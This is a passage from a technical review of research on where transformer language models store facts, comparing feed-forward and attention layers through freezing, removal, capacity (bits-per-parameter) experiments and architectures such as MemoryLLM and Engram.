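These explanations are compatible, because one feed-forward layer can contain both a general push towards common words and rarely used links to particular facts. A direct comparison would apply both methods to the same layers and test the model on the same questions. Merullo and colleagues came close by also using rank truncation on OLMo-2, but they report its effect on recitation and perplexity, not on factual questions.

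Their results for BalancedSubnet, which also removes only feed-forward weights, leave open whether a model must lose facts when its recitation is suppressed. BalancedSubnet lowered the TriviaQA score by 1.4 points, compared with 13.2 for the curvature edit. But on a set of factual relations, such as countries and their capitals, it lowered the score from 75% to 27% or less, while the curvature edit lowered it only to 64%.

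## Models trained with one kind of layer frozen, shrunk or missing

Training a new model without a given part directly tests whether the other layers can do that part's work. Cutting the part's weights from a finished model can't show this, because the other layers were trained alongside it, with little pressure to learn the same function.

Removing weights from a trained model can give a different result from training a model without them. In the models that Chang and Bergen studied, the first feed-forward layer held the largest share of the weights for bigram predictions, and removing all of those weights ruined the model. Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained a 40-block model with no feed-forward layers in the first six and last six blocks, and used the freed parameters to enlarge those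 in the other 28. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 1% lower than that of an ordinary model of the same size. Other layers can evidently learn to do what the first feed-forward layer does in an ordinary model.

### Freezing the feed-forward layers

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, compared four versions of a small transformer built like Llama. In the standard version, they trained every weight. In the second, they left all the feed-forward weights at their random starting values. In the third, they froze the query and key weights, which determine which positions each token attends to, but trained the value and output weights. In the fourth, they replaced the attention pattern with a fixed random mixture of positions that doesn't depend on the text, and trained everything else.

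One task tests storage. The model receives two numbers from 1 to 512 and must return a third, which the researchers chose at random for that pair. There are 512², or 262,144, possible pairs and each answer takes 9 bits, so the answers total about 2.36 million bits. Another task, which uses larger models, tests in-context recall. The prompt lists up to 30 pairs of symbols, then repeats the first symbol of one pair, and the model must give the second.

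| Version | Trainable parameters (storage task) | Table memorised | Bits per trainable parameter | In-context recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 790,400 | 100% | 2.98 | 100% |
| Frozen feed-forward layers | 394,880 | 19% | 1.13 | 100% |
| Frozen queries and keys | 724,352 | 69% | 2.25 | 97% |
| Random attention | 724,736 | 67% | 2.18 | 11% |

(The paper's text gives 1.13 as the figure for frozen queries and keys, but the accuracies and parameter counts confirm the table.)

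Freezing the feed-forward layers removed most of the model's storage but did not reduce its recall. With random attention, the model kept two-thirds of the table, but its recall was only 11%, no better than the score of about 13% it would get by picking one of the listed partners at random.

The storage comparison is uneven, because freezing the feed-forward layers halves the number of trainable parameters, while freezing queries and keys removes only 8%. (The recitation test with frozen attention had a similar imbalance.) Dividing by trainable parameters is meant to correct for this. At the standard model's rate of 2.98 bits per parameter, 394,880 trainable parameters could hold half the table, but the model with frozen feed-forward layers memorised only 19%, so having fewer trainable parameters doesn't explain the whole drop.

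But the remaining parameters are also of a different kind. The counts fit a model with 128-dimensional vectors, about 262,000 parameters in the embeddings and unembedding, and 132,000 in attention. Zhong and Andreas (2024), who devised the storage task, trained only the embeddings and unembedding of a similar model in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*. It memorised 5% of the table, or 0.4 bits per trainable parameter. Training attention as well seems to add about 14% of the table (330,000 bits), or 2.5 bits per attention weight. This estimate is rough because it combines two papers with different training settings. Still, it suggests that the figure of 1.13 bits per parameter is low largely because embeddings store this table poorly, and that attention weights store almost as much as the average weight in the standard model.

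Such sums are limited because the parts of a model don't store information independently. Training the query and key weights raises the share memorised from 69% to 100%. That adds 730,000 bits from 66,000 weights, or 11 bits per weight, several times what anyone has measured for a transformer's parameters. Trained queries and keys must therefore help the other weights store more. Dong and colleagues likewise conclude that attention and feed-forward layers work together to memorise, with feed-forward layers contributing more. Some of the feed-forward layers' contribution may also come from helping other weights store more.

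The scoring can also underestimate a model's capacity. The standard model memorised everything, so its true capacity could be higher than 2.98 bits. Wrong answers also count as zero bits. A model that had narrowed every answer down to two candidates would have stored 8 of the 9 bits, but it would get only half the answers right and score 4.5.

Freezing a layer also differs from removing it, because a frozen layer still applies a random nonlinear transformation. The recipe in *MLPs are Hebbians* shows that random neurons are useful when a trained matrix is applied to their outputs. A later attention layer or the unembedding could act as that matrix.

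Dong and colleagues also trained some versions on ordinary text. Freezing queries and keys raised perplexity from 16 to 22 on Wikipedia and from 21 to 24 on educational web pages, while random attention raised it to 42 and 59 respectively. They do not report perplexity for frozen feed-forward layers, so it remains open how much worse a language model would perform if only its attention and embeddings were trained.

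### Bits per parameter

The counting argument shows that storage must grow on the order of F log F bits for F arbitrary facts, but the constant has to come from experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, all chosen at random, in varied wording. One person's attributes contain about 47.6 bits, including 16 for the date of birth and 8 for the university. Specifying which million of 160 million possible names occur takes about 7 more bits per person. The names and attributes of a million people therefore contain about 55 million bits.

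The researchers calculated how much a model had stored from its loss on only the words that carry the facts. There are 300 possible universities, so a model that gives the right one a probability of 1/300 has stored nothing about it, and a model that gives it a probability of 1 has stored all 8.2 bits. When each fact came up 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. When each fact came up only 100 times, the figure fell to about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the facts about a million people takes about 27 million parameters.

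These models had learned facts rather than just memorizing passages. After extra training on questions about one half of the people, such as "What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?", they could answer the same questions about the other half.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings and found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. Each string has 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contains 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in total. The amount stored is the total information in the strings minus the bits needed to encode them with the model's help. For example, if the model gives each correct token a probability of 1/128 instead of 1/2,048, encoding a token takes 7 bits instead of 11. The model then counts as having stored 4 bits per token, even though it could hardly ever recite a whole string.

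As the researchers added more strings, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, the content of 36,000 strings. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision went unused.

| What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
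|---|---|
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2.0–2.3 |
| Biographies, 100 exposures | about 1 |
| Random strings, 16-bit numbers | 3.5 |
| Random strings, 32-bit numbers | 3.8 |
| Table of 512² random numbers | at least 2.98 |
| Random labels, another small transformer | 0.78 |

Part of the difference between 2 and 3.6 comes from what each measurement counts. With random strings, everything the model memorises counts. A model trained on biographies also needs weights for English sentences and for finding a fact under different wordings, which aren't counted. Consistent with this, capacity fell slightly when Allen-Zhu and Li had Llama 2 write the biographies, which added irrelevant details.

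The amount of training also differs. Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps of 2,048 strings, so a model trained on 100,000 strings processed each one about 20,000 times. A model trained on their largest dataset, 8 million strings, processed each string only about 250 times and stored little more than half as much as models trained on smaller datasets. They expected it to store more with further training.

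The last row of the table comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which followed the method of Morris and colleagues but used random labels. That result is a reason not to treat any of these figures as a constant of transformers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), for example, uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter to relate a model's size to how much factual knowledge it stores.

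### Smaller feed-forward layers, or none

These capacities are averages over whole models. Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether capacity depends on feed-forward layers by training some models with a quarter of the usual number of feed-forward neurons and others with no feed-forward layers. After 1,000 exposures, both kinds still stored about 2 bits per parameter. The researchers conclude that attention layers can store knowledge too, "contrary to conventional beliefs".

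The result is about facts stored per parameter. A block without its feed-forward layer has a third of the parameters and stores about a third as many facts, so a model needs three times as many such blocks to store the same number.

After only 100 exposures, the models with small feed-forward layers still matched the ordinary ones, but those with none stored less than two-thirds as much per parameter. This suggests that attention can hold facts but needs more repetition to learn them. The result agrees with Chen and colleagues' analysis, in which the feed-forward layer learns an association first because its early gradients are larger. The difference should matter most for rare facts. In an ordinary model, where both kinds of layer train together, the feed-forward layers may learn a fact before attention has learned much of it, though this experiment did not test that.

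Slow learning could also explain why Dong and colleagues measured only 1.13 bits with frozen feed-forward layers. They trained for 10,000 steps and considered batches of 256 to 1,024 examples for this task, so a model would see each of the 262,144 pairs at most about 40 times. That is well within the range where Allen-Zhu and Li's attention-only models fell behind.

The design of the feed-forward layer also affects how much a model stores when training is shorter. Gated layers, which most current models use, stored 1.3 times less than ungated layers after 100 exposures, but about the same amount after 1,000. Allen-Zhu and Li found gated layers less stable in training and suggest that this instability slows learning.

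Mixture-of-experts models, such as gpt-oss, also kept most of their capacity. With 32 experts per layer, they stored 1.3 times less per parameter than ordinary models after 1,000 exposures, even though they used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token. If all parameters store roughly equal amounts, feed-forward layers should hold a share of a model's facts close to their share of its parameters, which is two-thirds in an ordinary transformer and 98% in the larger gpt-oss model. They may therefore hold most facts mainly because they contain most of the parameters.

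### Stored vectors inside attention

Some researchers have redesigned the transformer to do without ordinary feed-forward layers. *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues, 2019) starts from the similarity between feed-forward and attention layers. If softmax replaces ReLU in the feed-forward formula V·f(K·x), the layer becomes an attention layer whose keys and values are fixed weights instead of vectors computed from the text.

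The "all-attention" model merges the attention and feed-forward layers. Each attention head has a set of trained key and value vectors, 1,024 or 2,048 per layer, which it adds to the keys and values from the text. A single softmax divides the head's attention among all of them, so more attention to the trained vectors leaves less for the text.

The change did not reduce accuracy. On enwik8, a standard set of Wikipedia text, a 39-million-parameter all-attention model needed 1.01 bits per character, compared with 1.02 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. A larger all-attention model matched an ordinary one at 0.98 bits with 114 million parameters instead of 209 million. Without the stored vectors, the larger model did poorly, but it also lost two-thirds of its parameters, so this doesn't show that the vectors were special. The experiment does show that a transformer can work without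 a separate feed-forward layer if it keeps a comparable set of trained keys and values elsewhere.

### Moving feed-forward layers to the middle

Ikeda and colleagues trained models with the same total number of parameters as a standard one, but with wider, otherwise ordinary feed-forward layers in some blocks and none in the others. They varied the share of blocks with a feed-forward layer from 10% to 90% and placed these blocks at the start, middle or end of the model.

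Putting the feed-forward layers in the middle 70% of blocks improved average benchmark results by 3.8% in a 12-block model with 285 million parameters. In two models with 570 million parameters, the gain was 1.8% with 24 blocks and 3.4% with 40. The 1.2-billion-parameter model improved by 1.3%. These are relative improvements, so a 1.3% gain raises an accuracy of 50% to 50.65%. The largest model's accuracy on a set of factual questions rose by 3.1%.

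The evidence for this exact arrangement is modest. It ranked only third in the smallest model, behind two versions with feed-forward layers in 90% of the blocks. However, concentrating the feed-forward layers in too few blocks clearly does harm. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 2% to 19% when only 10% to 30% of the blocks had them. The total number of parameters was unchanged, so lost storage space doesn't explain the increase. Ikeda and colleagues suggest that the models had too few nonlinear steps. This also fits the finding that factual recall in large models takes several steps, which a few very wide layers may not be able to perform.

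### Feed-forward layers that see only one token

*MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Apple in which the input to the feed-forward layers doesn't depend on attention. Every feed-forward layer receives the original embedding of the current token, regardless of the surrounding text, and adds its output to the residual stream. Attention works as usual. Each feed-forward layer's output for a given token is fixed after training, so an engineer can compute it once for the whole vocabulary and store the results in a table outside the processor's memory.

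A feed-forward layer can store a single token's usual associations, but not those of a name made of several tokens, because it processes each token separately. Attention has to combine tokens such as "Michael" and "Jordan".

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters in use after tabulation | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 737 million | 737 million | 19.7 | 25.5 |
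| MemoryLLM | 737 million | 245 million | 22.1 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary, smaller | 265 million | 265 million | 23.2 | 32.2 |

At equal total size, cutting the feed-forward layers off from the context raised perplexity by 12% on web text and 18% on Wikipedia. A model with about as many parameters as MemoryLLM keeps in use did worse than MemoryLLM, so feed-forward layers that receive only one token are useful, though less so than ordinary ones. Flex-MemoryLLM, a compromise, moves three-eighths of the feed-forward parameters into a linear layer that receives the context. With 1.2 billion parameters in total and 704 million in use, it came close to the ordinary model.

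Jaiswal and colleagues also tested what the trained layers contribute by scaling down their output. Halving it cut accuracy by 39% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but by only 4% on Winogrande, where the model works out what a pronoun refers to. They conclude that the layers matter more for recalling knowledge than for reasoning. The Winogrande result is weak support for this, because the model originally scored 52% and guessing between the two options gives 50%, so its score had little room to fall. PIQA, which asks two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, is a better comparison, since the model originally scored 70% and lost only 3% of that. The largest drop, 70%, was on LAMBADA, which Jaiswal and colleagues count as a recall task. Ikeda and colleagues describe it as a test of predicting a word from its context, so this drop is poor evidence about stored knowledge.

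### Lookup tables for short phrases

Engram, a design from DeepSeek and Peking University, adds a lookup table to a mixture-of-experts model. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, argue that ordinary transformers waste early layers on piecing together names and stock phrases that a table could supply directly. At certain layers, Engram works as follows:

1. Merge tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space.
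2. Take the last two tokens, the last three and so on up to a fixed length, and pass each sequence through several hash functions. Each function turns the sequence into a row number in a table of trained vectors.
3. Fetch these rows and join them into one vector.
4. Compare this vector with the residual stream to get a number between 0 and 1, multiply the vector by that number, and add the result to the stream after a small smoothing step.

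Unrelated phrases sometimes share a row, but they are unlikely to do so in every table. The comparison in the last step can also suppress a phrase that doesn't fit the context.

Cheng and colleagues tested how many of a model's parameters should be in the table. They moved some of the parameters not used for a given token from the experts to the table, while keeping the total number of parameters and the computation per token constant. The best models had 20% to 25% of these parameters in the table. In a model of about 10 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109, or perplexity by 1.4%. With about 60% in the table, the model was roughly as good as one with no table, and beyond that it was worse.

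A fixed table can thus do some of the work of feed-forward experts better than they do. The optimum suggests that the experts use part of their capacity for local word patterns, but it doesn't measure how much, because it shows only where the next parameter is most useful.

At 27 billion parameters, Engram scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, an exam of academic subjects, than a model with the same number of parameters and the same computation. It scored 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, and 97.0 rather than 84.2 on a test of finding several items in a long text. The larger gains outside MMLU suggest that the table does more than store extra facts. Cheng and colleagues attribute those gains to early layers and attention heads that no longer have to handle short phrases and can work on the rest of the text.

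### Keeping tokens apart

A model without feed-forward layers can also perform worse for reasons unrelated to storage. In 2021, Yihe Dong, Jean-Baptiste Cordonnier and Andreas Loukas proved that pure attention, meaning a stack of attention layers with no feed-forward layers or residual connections, "loses rank doubly exponentially with depth". The vectors at all positions converge on the same vector, so the tokens become indistinguishable.

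Repeated averaging causes the collapse. Suppose two positions hold the numbers 0 and 1, and each puts a weight of 0.7 on itself and 0.3 on the other. After one layer they hold 0.3 and 0.7, so the gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.4. After a second layer, the gap is 0.16. In a real attention layer, the weights also become more equal as the vectors become more alike, which speeds up the collapse. "Doubly exponentially" means the gap might go from 0.1 to 0.001 and then to 0.000000001.

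A feed-forward layer can widen small gaps again. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(50x − 20) turns 0.40 into 0 and 0.42 into 1. Residual connections also help. If each position adds the average to its own number instead of replacing it, 0 and 1 become 0.3 and 1.7, and the gap grows. All practical transformers have residual connections, so the theorem doesn't predict that they would collapse completely without feed-forward layers. Allen-Zhu and Li's attention-only models did not collapse completely.

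A milder form of the problem may remain. Dong and colleagues examined transformers in which they had trained only the embeddings and unembedding. Similarity between the final vectors of different tokens, measured by their covariance, rose from 0.002 with two layers to 0.054 with 32. Accuracy on sums of ten-digit numbers fell from 100% with two layers to 23% with 16. In the version with random attention, similarity stayed near 0.001 at both depths, and accuracy remained at 100%. The researchers attribute this to how they scaled the random attention, but they also trained the feed-forward layers in this version, which could have kept the tokens' vectors from becoming similar.

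He and colleagues found the same kind of damage when they removed feed-forward layers from already trained models, which made tokens harder to distinguish. A model without these layers may score poorly on a test of facts because it has too little room to store the answers, or because it doesn't distinguish one subject from another.
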